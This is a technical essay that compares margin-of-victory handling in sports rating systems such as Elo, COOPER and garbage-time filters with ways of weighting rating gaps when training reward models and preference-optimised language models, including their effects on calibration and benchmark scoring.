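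The order can change if the minority feels more strongly than the majority. Suppose that 60% of raters find B slightly better and 40% find A much better. With weights of 1 and 3, the total weight is 0.6 for B and 1.2 for A, so the scaled loss gives A the higher score. The order can reverse for majorities of up to 75% with these weights, and up to 91% with weights of 1 and 10. A developer might want this if the reward is meant to reflect how strongly raters feel as well as how many prefer each response, but it is a mistake if the reward is meant to predict which response people will choose.

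Inflated differences are a problem when a system uses the implied probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives routing and safety gating as examples, and recommends an extra calibration layer to convert reward scores into probabilities. A service that asks for human review whenever confidence is below 80% would skip review in the 75% example, because the inflated estimate is 85%. A calibration layer that rescales all differences by one factor can correct uniform inflation, as in the football ratings, but not inflation that varies from topic to topic.

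Reinforcement learning is also sensitive to the size of rewards. PPO training typically balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. Increasing every reward difference by a fifth has the same effect as cutting that penalty by a sixth, and the developer can raise the penalty to compensate. Uneven inflation, however, changes the trade-offs between qualities. Suppose that raters prefer accuracy and brevity 75% of the time each, but report large gaps only for accuracy. A scaled loss could then assign 1.70 to accuracy and 1.10 to brevity, and the language model would learn to give up brevity for accuracy more readily than the raters' choices alone would justify.

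The bias can also grow from round to round if a model's own reward differences determine the weights for its next round of training. Suppose human raters still choose the winners, but the weights make log(a/b) equal to half of the model's current reward difference. For a pair with 75% agreement, the difference starts at 1.10 and rises to 1.65, 1.92 and 2.06 in the next three rounds. It levels off at 2.20, which implies 90% agreement. If log(a/b) equalled the whole reward difference, the difference would grow by 1.10 in every round.

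If the model also chooses the winners, even a mild bias accumulates. If it picks each winner at random according to its predicted probability, and log(a/b) is only 16% of the reward difference, as in the football data, the difference grows by 16% a round and passes 2.2 after five rounds. Football ratings don't keep growing like this, because teams keep playing real games, and a team with an inflated rating loses more often than the system predicts.

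### Strong verdicts in Arena-Hard

Benchmarks that rank language models can have the same bias. In Arena-Hard, a judge model compares each model's answers to 500 prompts with those of a baseline model, and sees each pair in both orders. The judge chooses among five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) explains that Arena-Hard counts a strong preference as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win. The benchmark then fits a Bradley-Terry model and reports a win rate against the baseline. This scoring is a scaled loss with a weight of 3 for strong preferences and 1 for slight ones.

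Suppose a model gets 30% strong wins, 30% slight wins, 10% ties, 20% slight losses and 10% strong losses. Counting every win once and every tie as a half gives a win rate of 65%. Arena-Hard's weights give the model 125 units and the baseline 55, for a win rate of 69%. The published "win rate" is therefore the model's share of the weighted verdicts, not the share of prompts on which it gives the better answer.

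Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) say in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* that penalising big losses more heavily helped to separate models. Stretching the scores can't do this alone, because it stretches the confidence intervals too. For the weighting to help, strong verdicts would have to be more reliable than slight ones, and Yorke's results suggest that they are more repeatable. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, then reran the judge without changing anything. The outcome changed on 43.4% of prompts that had been exact ties, 17.6% of those with a slight preference on average across the two answer orders, and 5.5% of those with a strong preference in both orders. But a judge can repeat the same mistake, so these rates don't show how often a strong verdict is right.

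Yorke also scored the main comparisons with five equally spaced levels and with Arena-Hard's weights, and reached the same conclusions. This gives limited reassurance about inflation, because Yorke chose two models whose published comparison was close to 50%. Inflation is smallest between evenly matched models, so testing for it would require a clear favourite.

The amount of inflation depends on how readily the judge gives strong verdicts. Li and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus was less likely than GPT-4-Turbo to call an answer significantly better. Yi-34B-Chat scored 23.1 with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and 46.6 with Claude, a 2.9-fold increase in its odds against the baseline. Softer verdicts alone could at most triple the odds, and an increase close to that limit would require nearly every loss to be strong under GPT-4-Turbo and slight under Claude, so the judges probably also disagreed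 about many of the winners.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports a Brier score of 0.069 for Arena-Hard, compared with 0.09 for MT-Bench and 0.11 for AlpacaEval 2. A Brier score is the average squared error of probability forecasts, so lower is better. Here the forecasts are about which of two models ranks higher among human voters, not the rate at which one model's answers beat the other's. Arena-Hard could therefore score well even if its win rates were inflated. The three benchmarks also differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what the weights contribute.

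Other methods use the strength of a verdict without counting the verdict several times. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) converts each verdict into a preference between 0 and 1. If the judge gives 0.9 to one model, the other gets 0.1, so every comparison has a total weight of 1. This produced more accurate rankings than rounding each verdict to a win or a loss. *JudgeArena* (2026) gives more influence to comparisons in which the judge's scores are further apart. In a test on 2,000 Chatbot Arena battles among 20 models, its Elo ratings differed from those based on human votes by an average of 54 points, and the error was larger when verdicts were treated as simple wins and losses. This error is stronger evidence on inflation than a rank correlation would be, because stretched ratings would increase it even if every model were in the right order.

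### Evidence on calibration

Researchers don't appear to have published a direct comparison of reward-model calibration with and without weighting by rating gap. A close parallel comes from medical statistics, where analysts sometimes give extra weight to patients with a rare disease. If 10% of patients have the disease and each counts nine times, a logistic regression with no other information will predict a 50% risk for everyone. The weighting multiplies the odds by the ratio of the weights, as in the scaled loss. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) examines the damage such corrections do in logistic regression. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction* reviews this literature and notes that resampling can badly distort predicted risks without making a model much better at telling high-risk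 patients from low-risk ones.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses. They converted each model's scores into probabilities and compared these with how often the model was right. Better-calibrated models were usually more accurate. They did not compare training losses, and they left the effects of poor calibration on language model training to future work.

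The closest test of weighted losses comes from Afsharrad and colleagues, who fitted label thresholds to the reward differences of models that were already trained. On a seven-level scale, the predicted label was off by an average of 2.67 levels for the scaled loss, 2.18 for the margin loss and 1.73 for soft labels, compared with 1.06 when the thresholds and the model were trained together. This order is consistent with weighting distorting the size of reward differences. But they didn't test a model trained with the regular loss, so the results don't show whether weighting increased the error.

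Another of their results suggests that weighting may not be the main cause of overconfidence. A model trained with the regular loss ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly, by an average reward difference of 3.8, which corresponds to 98% confidence in the wrong response. Their ordinal model made 282 errors, with an average difference of 0.5. The regular loss had no weights, so log(a/b) can't explain its errors. Even with weights from 1 to 3, the bias is at most 1.10, much less than 3.8. Eight passes through the same training pairs may have pushed the scores within each pair too far apart.

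Researchers could test the derivation directly by training two reward models on the same pairs, one with the regular loss and one with the scaled loss, and comparing their predicted probabilities with the choices of raters whose votes were not used in training. If the derivation is right, the scaled model's reward differences should be too large by about log(a/b), which the researchers could calculate in advance from the raters' stated gaps.

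## Predicting the margin instead of weighting by it

Margin-weighted Elo treats a 30-point win as strong evidence even when the winner was a 30-point favourite. Silver's correction cancels the resulting drift on average. Another approach avoids the drift by predicting the score margin before the game and changing the ratings in proportion to the prediction error. A favourite that wins by about the predicted margin then gains almost nothing, and one that barely wins can lose rating.

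### COOPER's expected margin

*Introducing COOPER* describes a college basketball rating system of this kind, which Nate Silver's site, Silver Bulletin, launched in March 2026. Its predecessor, SBCB, raised a team's rating after every win. If Duke was a 35-point favourite over Cal State Bakersfield and won by 1 point, SBCB would still raise Duke's rating, but COOPER would lower it.

COOPER converts a rating lead into an expected margin, at about 28.5 rating points for each point on the scoreboard. After the game it adds 6 points to the winner's margin, so a 67–64 win counts like a 70–61 win. It allows for this bonus in advance, according to each team's chance of winning. With μ for a team's expected margin and P for its chance of winning, the prediction is

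expected margin with bonus = μ + 6 × (2P − 1)

Suppose a team leads its opponent by 285 rating points, which makes it a 10-point favourite. If margins vary around that prediction in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the team's chance of winning is 84%. The expected bonus is 4.1 points, so the full prediction is 14.1 points.

| Result for a 10-point favourite | Margin with bonus | Error |
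|---|---|---|
| Wins by 30 | 36 | +21.9 |
| Wins by 10 | 16 | +1.9 |
| Wins by 3 | 9 | −5.1 |
| Loses by 3 | −9 | −23.1 |

This favourite has to win by at least 9 points for its rating to rise. A team favoured by less than about 5 points gains from any win, because the bonus is larger than the shortfall.

Silver Bulletin chose a 6-point bonus for winning because it gave the best predictions, but Kvam and Sokol's data on rematches imply a smaller one. The bonus adds 12 points to the gap between a narrow win and a narrow loss, which on Kvam and Sokol's curve is worth about 8 percentage points in the return game. In their data, narrow winners did only about 2 percentage points better than narrow losers. The disagreement might arise because their data cover four seasons of conference games, whereas COOPER's go back to 1949–50, or because COOPER measures the bonus after allowing for each team's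 rating.

### Why a linear margin became acceptable

COOPER doesn't discount large margins. Silver Bulletin argues that basketball teams ease off once they have a big lead, so the final margin may understate the difference between the teams. Silver had earlier cited much the same habit, playing the reserves in the last minutes, as a reason to discount large wins. The two arguments are compatible because a blowout's final margin can be both too small on average and unusually noisy.

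COOPER handles the noise by giving less weight to games with less predictable margins. It projects a standard deviation for each game's margin and weights the game in inverse proportion to it. The standard deviation rises with the difference between the teams and is larger in non-conference games outside the national tournament. A game with a standard deviation of 12.5 points counts 80% as much as one with a standard deviation of 10. COOPER sets this weight before the game, so it is the same whether the favourite wins or loses. A weight based on the final margin is usually larger when the favourite wins, which causes the autocorrelation problem.

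Predicting the margin also achieves much of what a discount on large margins did, because many blowouts are mismatches in which the predicted margin is already large. If a 25-point favourite wins by 30, the error is 5 points, whereas an Elo system that multiplied K by the margin would multiply it by 30.

COOPER picks the winner in about 1% more games than SBCB did. Silver Bulletin credits this to letting ratings fall after a win, but it also raised K from 38 to 55, reduced the allowance for travel, and carried over more of each team's rating between seasons. It is therefore unclear how much the new treatment of margins contributed.

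### Deriving the update

COOPER's designers tuned their rule by testing it on past games. A similar rule can be derived from a probability model of the score. The general method in *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* is to choose a distribution for the result that depends on the ratings, then move each rating in the direction that makes the observed result more likely. The clearest example uses the Skellam distribution, which describes the difference between two independent Poisson counts, such as the goals scored by two soccer teams.

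Let x = α(r(A) − r(B)), where α is a constant that sets the scale of the ratings. Team A scores e^x goals on average and team B scores e^(−x). The probability that A wins by s goals, with s negative for a defeat, is

P(s) = exp(s x − e^x − e^(−x)) × I(s)

where I(s) is a factor that depends on s but not on the ratings. Taking logarithms gives

log P(s) = s x − e^x − e^(−x) + log I(s)

The derivative with respect to x is s − (e^x − e^(−x)). Since e^x and e^(−x) are the two teams' average goals, the bracket is A's expected margin. Differentiating with respect to A's rating multiplies the result by α, so the update is

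change in A's rating = Kα × (actual margin − expected margin)

B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If x = 0.8, team A averages 2.23 goals and team B 0.45, for an expected margin of 1.78. A one-goal win lowers A's rating by 0.78Kα, and a four-goal win raises it by 2.22Kα.

If the ratings are right, the actual margin equals the expected margin on average, so the average update is zero. This holds for both favourites and underdogs, without a correction like Silver's. *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* proves the same for any distribution that meets mild conditions. It also proves that if one team's rating is too high and all the others are right, that team's rating falls on average.

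The proof doesn't guarantee that every rating will settle at its true value. In one of the paper's three-player simulations, a rating's long-run average differs from the player's true skill. The result also depends on the choice of distribution. In this version of the Skellam model, two equal teams average one goal each, and their margin has a standard deviation of 1.4. That spread is plausible for soccer but far too narrow for basketball, where the standard deviation is about 11. Even in soccer, draws are more common than the Skellam distribution predicts.

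A bell curve with a fixed standard deviation τ suits basketball better. The same steps give an update proportional to the error divided by the variance, (s − μ)/τ². COOPER divides by the standard deviation instead, so it reduces the influence of mismatches less than this model would.

### Ordered categories, a learned curve and separate ratings

An analyst who doesn't trust any distribution for the exact margin can sort margins into ordered categories. *G-Elo* (Szczecinski, 2022) does this while keeping the form of the Elo update. It assigns each category a score between 0 and 1, and the rating changes in proportion to the score of the observed category minus the expected score. The category scores come from how often each category occurred in past seasons.

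For American football with a cut-off at 10 points, the scores are 0 for a loss by more than 10, 0.30 for a narrower loss, 0.50 for a tie, 0.70 for a win by 10 or less, and 1 for a bigger win. In this model, a favourite with an 81% chance of winning has an expected score of 0.75. A big win raises its rating by 0.25 times the step size, and a narrow win lowers it by 0.05 times the step size. A narrow win lowers a team's rating whenever its chance of winning is above about 75%. All wins by more than 10 points count the same, so the method also limits the effect of extreme margins.

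Szczecinski chose the category scores using data from five seasons and tested the ratings on the second halves of the next five. In the National Football League, accuracy rose from 63.8% with wins, losses and ties to 66.6% with seven categories, or 18 more correct predictions out of 640. In soccer's English Premier League, the probability forecasts improved slightly but accuracy fell from 54.4% to 53.9%. Category scores based on simple frequencies predicted slightly better than scores fitted by optimisation, which may have overfitted the training seasons.

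Shorewala and Yang (2025), in *Beyond Winning*, keep the Elo update and add a second term for the margin. Their system, MOVDA, changes a team's rating by

K × (result − expected result) + λ × (margin − expected margin)

where λ controls the influence of the margin. The expected margin is α tanh(βΔR) + γ + δH. ΔR is the rating difference, and H is 1 at home, −1 away and 0 on a neutral court. The tanh function is S-shaped, so the expected margin rises steadily for small rating differences and levels off for large ones. Shorewala and Yang estimated α, β, γ and δ from past games. Only the margin term allows for home advantage, so the result term rewards teams slightly too much for winning at home and makes up for it when they play away.

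The study used 13,619 NBA games from 2013 to 2023 and kept the last tenth, about 1,360 games, for the final comparison. A lower Brier score means better forecasts.

| System | Brier score | Accuracy | Games until a new rating settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOVDA | 0.2258 | 63.32% | 166 |
| Glicko-2 | 0.2264 | 63.18% | 189 |
| Plain Elo | 0.2274 | 62.77% | 193 |
| Elo weighted by margin | 0.2282 | 63.18% | 199 |
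| TrueSkill | 0.2294 | 62.66% | 192 |

Glicko-2 and TrueSkill are rating systems that also track how uncertain each rating is. MOVDA's headline improvement is a Brier score 1.54% lower than that of TrueSkill, the weakest system on both measures. Shorewala and Yang also report a 0.58% gain in accuracy, slightly less than MOVDA's lead of 0.66 percentage points over TrueSkill in the table. MOVDA's Brier score is 0.66% lower than plain Elo's, and it picked about two more winners than Glicko-2 in the whole test. Its ratings also settle faster, which is a more substantial gain than these improvements in prediction.

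Margin-weighted Elo picked more winners than plain Elo but had a worse Brier score. Inflated rating differences would produce this pattern, because they make forecasts overconfident without changing which team ranks higher. The two methods' results are close enough that chance could also explain the pattern.

*Predicting outcomes for games of skill by redefining what it means to win* (Moreland and Superdock, 2018) runs a separate Elo system for each possible margin n, in which a team counts as the winner only if it wins by more than n points. This avoids having to choose a curve for the expected margin. Each team has many ratings, one for every handicap it might give or receive. Comparing one team's rating when giving n points with the other's rating when receiving n gives the chance that the first team wins by more than n. Repeating this for every n produces the whole distribution of margins.

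Each of these systems is plain Elo with a different definition of winning, so none has a margin weight that could favour the stronger team. For football games from 2009 to 2017, the predicted margins were slightly less accurate than betting lines, which also reflect injuries and weather. The forecast distributions were well calibrated overall. Moreland and Superdock warn that the ratings for large margins are unreliable, because few games are decided by that much.

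### Regression and soft labels

In reward learning, the simplest equivalent of predicting the margin is predicting each response's rating. The difference between two responses' rewards then predicts their rating gap, and training lowers that difference if it is too large. The regression model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* was trained this way, and it scored slightly higher on RewardBench than models trained from scratch on pairs with the scaled or margin loss. But separate ratings miss many slight preferences, and further pairwise training with the scaled loss improved the regression model.

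Soft labels apply the same idea to pairs. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, replace the usual target of 1 for the preferred response with

target = σ(γm)

where m is the rating gap and γ is a constant tuned on validation data. The training step for the reward difference Δr is the target minus σ(Δr), so training stops when Δr = γm. If a judge rates two responses 9 and 6 and γ is 0.5, the target is σ(1.5), or 0.82. A model that scores the responses 3 apart predicts 0.95, so the step is −0.14 and the reward difference shrinks. The margin and scaled losses would both increase it.

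Kim and colleagues compared their method, MMPO, with DPO on MT-bench, where GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10. They trained Gemma models on UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings from GPT-4, and on SHP, a dataset with net votes from Reddit users.

| Model and data | Before preference training | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
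| 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The gains are large on the Reddit data and small on GPT-4's ratings. DPO made the 7B model worse on the Reddit data, probably because it treats a pair separated by a few votes the same as one with a clear winner. When Kim and colleagues used the UltraFeedback-trained models to rank responses on RewardBench, the 7B model scored 75.6 with MMPO and 73.0 with DPO, and the 2B model scored 62.3 with MMPO and 59.4 with DPO.

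A target margin helps only if it suits the pair. Identity preference optimization (IPO) also gives DPO-style training a finite target, but it uses the same one for every pair. In Kim and colleagues' test of the 7B model on UltraFeedback, IPO scored only 6.50 on MT-bench.

NVIDIA's reward-aware preference optimization, which the company used for its Nemotron-4 340B models in 2024, takes the rating gap from a reward model's scores. It trains the language model so that its implied reward difference matches η times that gap, where η is a scaling constant. The loss is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence between σ(η × gap) and σ(Δr), which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The training step is σ(η × gap) − σ(Δr), the same as for a soft label, and the methods differ only in where the gap comes from. If the reward model's score differences are inflated, for instance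 because a developer trained it with a margin loss, the language model learns the inflated targets.

### Learning the thresholds

With soft labels, a developer still has to decide what probability "slightly better" stands for. The ordinal model of Afsharrad and colleagues learns this from the data, by adjusting the thresholds between labels during training. If a label's interval runs from a lower threshold to an upper one, its probability at reward difference d is

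P(label) = σ(upper − d) − σ(lower − d)

Differentiating the logarithm gives a simple training step:

step = σ(upper − d) + σ(lower − d) − 1

The step is zero when d is at the midpoint between the two thresholds, positive when d is below the midpoint and negative when d is above it. The top label has no upper threshold, so the first term is 1 and the step becomes σ(lower − d), as in the margin loss.

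Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 in either direction. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 then corresponds to "about equal", one between 0.5 and 1.5 corresponds to "slightly better", and so on. For a pair with a true reward difference of 1, the table compares the ordinal step with the steps under a scaled loss and a margin loss, both of which use values of 1, 2 and 3 and leave out ties.

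| Rater's label | Probability | Ordinal step | Scaled step | Margin step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | 18.2% | +0.82 | +0.81 | +0.88 |
| A better | 19.5% | +0.44 | +0.54 | +0.73 |
| A slightly better | 24.5% | 0.00 | +0.27 | +0.50 |
| About equal | 19.5% | −0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| B slightly better | 10.7% | −0.74 | −0.73 | −0.88 |
| B better | 4.7% | −0.89 | −1.46 | −0.95 |
| B much better | 2.9% | −0.97 | −2.19 | −0.98 |
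| Average | | 0.00 | +0.11 | +0.26 |

The model predicts "A slightly better", so that label leaves the difference unchanged. If the model had scored the responses 2 apart, the same label would produce a step of −0.44, much as a narrow win lowers a strong favourite's rating in COOPER. The average ordinal step is zero, so the difference stays at 1. The scaled loss would raise it to 1.41 and the margin loss to 2.94. Part of that rise comes from leaving out ties, since the regular loss would settle at 1.23.

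Afsharrad and colleagues also tested a version that learns separate thresholds for each direction, and an "all-threshold" loss. The all-threshold loss treats every threshold as its own contest, as Moreland and Superdock do with handicaps, but gives each response only one score. The table shows results averaged over three base models and two datasets. RM-Bench, like RewardBench, tests whether a reward model scores the better response higher.

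| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, same thresholds in both directions | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Scaled loss | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Margin loss | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| All-threshold loss | 75.3 | 60.7 |
| Ordinal, separate thresholds | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 |

The version with the same thresholds in both directions had the highest overall score in seven of the twelve comparisons. On RM-Bench, its average lead over the better of the margin and scaled losses was 1.0 point, smaller than on RewardBench. Every run used the same random seed. The other two ordinal methods did no better than the margin loss, so learning thresholds isn't enough by itself. Soft labels came last on both benchmarks, whereas MMPO clearly improved on DPO, possibly because MMPO tunes γ for each dataset, while a fixed list of probabilities may suit a dataset badly.

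Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the thresholds and rewards can grow without limit if the model fits every training label, so they add a penalty on large thresholds. They also find that the ordinal model's mistakes on RewardBench have much smaller reward differences than those of a model trained with the regular loss. Some of this improvement may be a change of scale, because keeping the thresholds small also keeps the reward differences small on both correct and wrong pairs.

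*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a model, OPRM, to predict how likely a response is to get each rating on a scale. OPRM then calculates the chance that the chosen response gets a higher rating than the rejected one. On the three benchmarks other than RewardBench, a 32-billion-parameter version averaged 68.5, compared with 64.3 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model built on a different base model. But OPRM doesn't predict the rating gap. Its loss keeps moving the chosen response towards the top of the scale and the rejected one towards the bottom, however close they are in quality. Extra training on labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" limits this by tying each response to part of the scale, and it raised the average by 0.3 to 1.0 points.

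### Whether these methods avoid inflation

Predicting the gap prevents inflation if the model describes the raters correctly. To see what happens when it doesn't, suppose the thresholds stay as in the worked example but one group of pairs gets an unusual mix of labels. The table gives the share of raters who would prefer A according to each loss, excluding ties. The soft labels use Afsharrad and colleagues' example targets of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95.

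| Loss | Labels follow the ordinal model (true share 77%) | All raters say "better" (true share 75%) | 75% say A is much better, 25% say B is slightly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 77% | 75% | 75% |
| Scaled | 80% | 75% | 90% |
| Margin | 95% | 94% | 98% |
| Soft labels | 69% | 68% | 78% |
| Ordinal | 77% | 83% | 98% |

The ordinal model is exact in the first case, but in the last it overstates agreement more than the scaled loss does. Under its assumptions, when three quarters of raters find A much better, almost nobody should prefer B, so it treats the minority as unlikely accidents. Soft labels understate agreement in the first two cases, because a target of 0.85 already allows for raters who disagree and the votes for B count that disagreement a second time. Soft labels suit data with one combined label per pair better than data that keep every vote.

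Similarly, a team that loses six games by 1 point and wins four by 20 has an average margin of +7.4, so a model of margins rates it above its opponents despite its losing record. That is often right, because luck decides many close games and the team would probably win more of them in future. But a 75% or 60% majority of raters with mild views may go on choosing the same response every time, and a reward model meant to predict choices should follow them.

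All the ordinal versions assume that a single set of thresholds applies to every rater and topic. In Meta's Llama 2 data, "significantly better" implied a much larger reward difference for safety than for helpfulness, which casts doubt on that assumption. Afsharrad and colleagues found that moving labels by one level hardly affected accuracy, even when they changed every label. RewardBench scores stayed between 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 for the original labels. Learned thresholds can adjust for an error that all raters share, but not for differences between raters, because no single set would be right for everyone.

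Using the same thresholds in both directions assumes that raters are equally ready to call either response much better. The order of the two responses is usually arbitrary, so this mainly means assuming that raters have no position bias. The better results with shared thresholds suggest that the assumption does little harm in the HelpSteer data.

Soft labels based on σ(γm) assume that equal steps in the rating mean equal steps in reward. That is doubtful for Reddit votes, because a gap of 50 votes can reflect how many people saw a comment as well as how good it was. Regression makes a similar assumption about its rating scale.

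COOPER's win bonus suggests a partial remedy. If the team with six narrow losses played all ten games against the same opponent on a neutral court, and margins had a standard deviation of 10 points, the bonus would reduce its estimated strength from 7.4 points to about 4.2. A developer could do something similar by adding the regular Bradley-Terry loss to the ordinal loss, which would pull the reward difference towards the raters' choices. Like the 6-point bonus, the weight on the added loss could be whatever best predicts choices the model hasn't seen.

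## Garbage time and uninformative gaps

A rating system that predicts the margin can subtract the expected margin from a blowout, but it still counts every point in the final score equally. Some of those points come in garbage time, when the result is no longer in doubt and neither team is playing to win. Analysts with play-by-play records can exclude those minutes if they know when scoring stops being informative.

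### When scoring stops being informative

Ken Pomeroy, who publishes the KenPom college basketball ratings, looked for that point using rematches, as Kvam and Sokol did, but with part of a game instead of the whole. He grouped games by the lead with five minutes left and measured the margin over those five minutes alone. He then correlated that margin with the margin in the same teams' other meeting that season, after adjusting for home court. Because the lead is about the same in every game in a group, the correlation shows what the last five minutes add beyond that lead.

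The correlation is 0.11 for games that were tied with five minutes left and about 0.15 for leads of 0 to 5 points. It then falls as the lead grows, reaching zero for leads of 18 to 23 points. With two minutes left, the correlation turns negative for leads beyond 15 points. Pomeroy suggests that the winning team may be quicker to send in its least-used players, or that there are too few such games to trust the figures.

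Five minutes is only an eighth of a college game, so even a correlation of 0.11 can be informative. Kvam and Sokol's data imply a correlation of roughly 0.2 between the margins of two whole games, and on that basis five typical minutes would give about 0.07. The end of a tied game therefore seems at least as informative as any other five minutes. The tied group has close to 1,000 games, so its correlation has a standard error of about 0.03. If the other groups are similar in size, the lead at which the correlation reaches zero is uncertain by several points.

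The test can also show that some minutes are worth keeping. The NCAA, which runs US college sports, ignored the margin in overtime games when it introduced its NET rankings. Pomeroy found that those margins had a correlation of 0.16 with the teams' other meeting, no lower than the correlation for the last five minutes of a close game.

### Rules for dropping minutes

Pomeroy's figures are averages, so they can't identify when garbage time began in a particular game. The *Stats Guide* from Cleaning the Glass, an NBA statistics site, gives a rule for this. Garbage time can start only in the fourth quarter, when the lead is at least 25 points with 12 to 9 minutes left, 20 points with 9 to 6 minutes left, or 10 points in the last 6 minutes. The two teams must also have no more than two starters on the court between them. If the game becomes close again, the earlier minutes count, so minutes played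 with a 30-point lead are not garbage time if the lead later shrinks to 8. The rule is meant to leave some garbage time in rather than remove competitive minutes.

In *Throwing Garbage Time in the Trash*, Mahfouf and Bornn based their rule on comebacks in more than 12,000 NBA games from 2007 to 2017. For each moment in the fourth quarter, they found the second-largest deficit from which a team had come back to at least force overtime, then added one point. The game is in garbage time when the lead exceeds that total. Using the second-largest deficit keeps one unusual comeback from setting the limit.

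By this definition, the trailing team gains 0.25 points per minute in garbage time, or 12 points over a full game. In 2015–16 the Golden State Warriors outscored opponents by 13.78 points per 48 minutes before garbage time and were outscored by 15.66 during it, respectively the best and worst figures in the league. Garbage time therefore consistently favours the weaker team, so its effect doesn't average out over a season as noise would.

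T-Rank's ratings include each team's average lead over the course of a game. To limit the effect of garbage time, T-Rank stops updating that average once the game is no longer in question, according to the *T-Rank FAQ*. A team that builds a 25-point lead and then rests its starters keeps the average it had at that point. Torvik leaves open whether this improves the ratings.

Removing garbage time also removes data. Mahfouf and Bornn predicted players' statistics from those of the previous season, with and without garbage time. Leaving it out improved predictions only for players above about 1,500 minutes a season for offensive rebounds and 1,800 for assists. For other players, losing those minutes hurt the predictions more than removing the distortion helped.

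Garbage time can create a pattern in whole-game statistics that appears in neither normal time nor garbage time alone. In *How Garbage Time Changes Basketball Stats*, Oliver (2016) measured the correlation between a team's offence and its defence. A positive value means that teams tend to score well in games where they defend badly, as they would if they played up or down to their opponents. The correlation was +0.20 over whole games, but −0.12 in normal time and −0.08 in garbage time.

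Oliver attributes the swing to good teams playing badly in garbage time and bad teams playing well. A team that scores freely early builds a big lead, and its reserves then concede more. High scoring in one part of the game therefore goes with heavy conceding in the other, which raises the whole-game correlation. This may not account for the whole swing. Garbage time took up only 5.5% to 11.2% of teams' minutes in 2015–16 by Mahfouf and Bornn's stricter definition, so Oliver's definition may be broader, or teams may start to ease off earlier.

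A filter removes part of a game, while a discount, such as a logarithm or a cap, applies to the final margin. Suppose a team leads by 24 points with eight minutes left, and its reserves then lose the rest of the game by 12. A filter that drops the last eight minutes keeps the 24-point lead at full weight. A discount applies to the final margin of 12 and can't recover the lead. If the reserves instead extend the lead to 36, the filter still records 24, but a discount reduces the influence of the extra points without separating them from those scored in the 32 minutes when both teams were trying.

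### The equivalent for preference pairs

A preference label is a single judgment of a whole pair of responses, with no equivalent of a game's play-by-play, so a developer can drop the pair or change its weight but can't remove only the uninformative part of the gap. Separate ratings for each attribute are a partial exception. If one response gets the facts wrong, a developer could count the difference in correctness and ignore the difference in style. Labels for each step of a mathematical solution are closer to a play-by-play. After the first wrong step, later ratings mostly reflect the consequences of that mistake, so a developer could stop counting there, much as T-Rank freezes the lead.

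Garbage time suggests the hypothesis that, once the rejected response in a pair has plainly failed, a larger gap reflects how badly it failed and gives little information about what makes the chosen response good. An answer that is far better than gibberish may be excellent or mediocre. If this is right, making the rejected response worse should eventually stop helping, while improving the chosen response should continue to help.

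Pomeroy's method suggests a direct check in which other raters compare the chosen response with a third response to the same prompt. If chosen responses labelled "much better" beat the third response no more often than those labelled "better", the extra gap came from the faults of the rejected response. The re-annotation test can't show this because it repeats the same pair.

### Changing one response at a time

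The closest existing experiment is in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025). Pan, Cai and colleagues used a reward model to sort responses to each prompt into five levels of quality. They then took an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open language model, that had only been trained to imitate example answers, and trained it with DPO on different combinations of these levels. The table shows its win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers and averaged over three runs. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7.

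| Chosen | Rejected | Open Assistant 2 prompts | UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best adds 10.7 points, while lowering the rejected response from high to worst adds only 2.9. The worst rejected responses still gave the best result on both sets of prompts, so this experiment shows no point at which a larger gap stops helping.

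Pan and colleagues also changed the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical. Increasing the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 on the reward model's scale raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and increasing it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised it by 0.8. When they held the gap roughly constant and improved the chosen responses by 2 to 3 units, the win rate rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Per unit, improving the chosen responses therefore raised the win rate by 2.3 to 4.0 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.9 for widening the gap.

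They explain this with a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss. If chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the trained model's probability for a response y is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × [π_w(y) / π_l(y)]^(1/β)

where π₀ is the reference model. Replacing bad rejected responses with terrible ones changes π_l mainly among responses that π_w almost never produces. The ratio is close to zero there in either case, so the trained model changes little.

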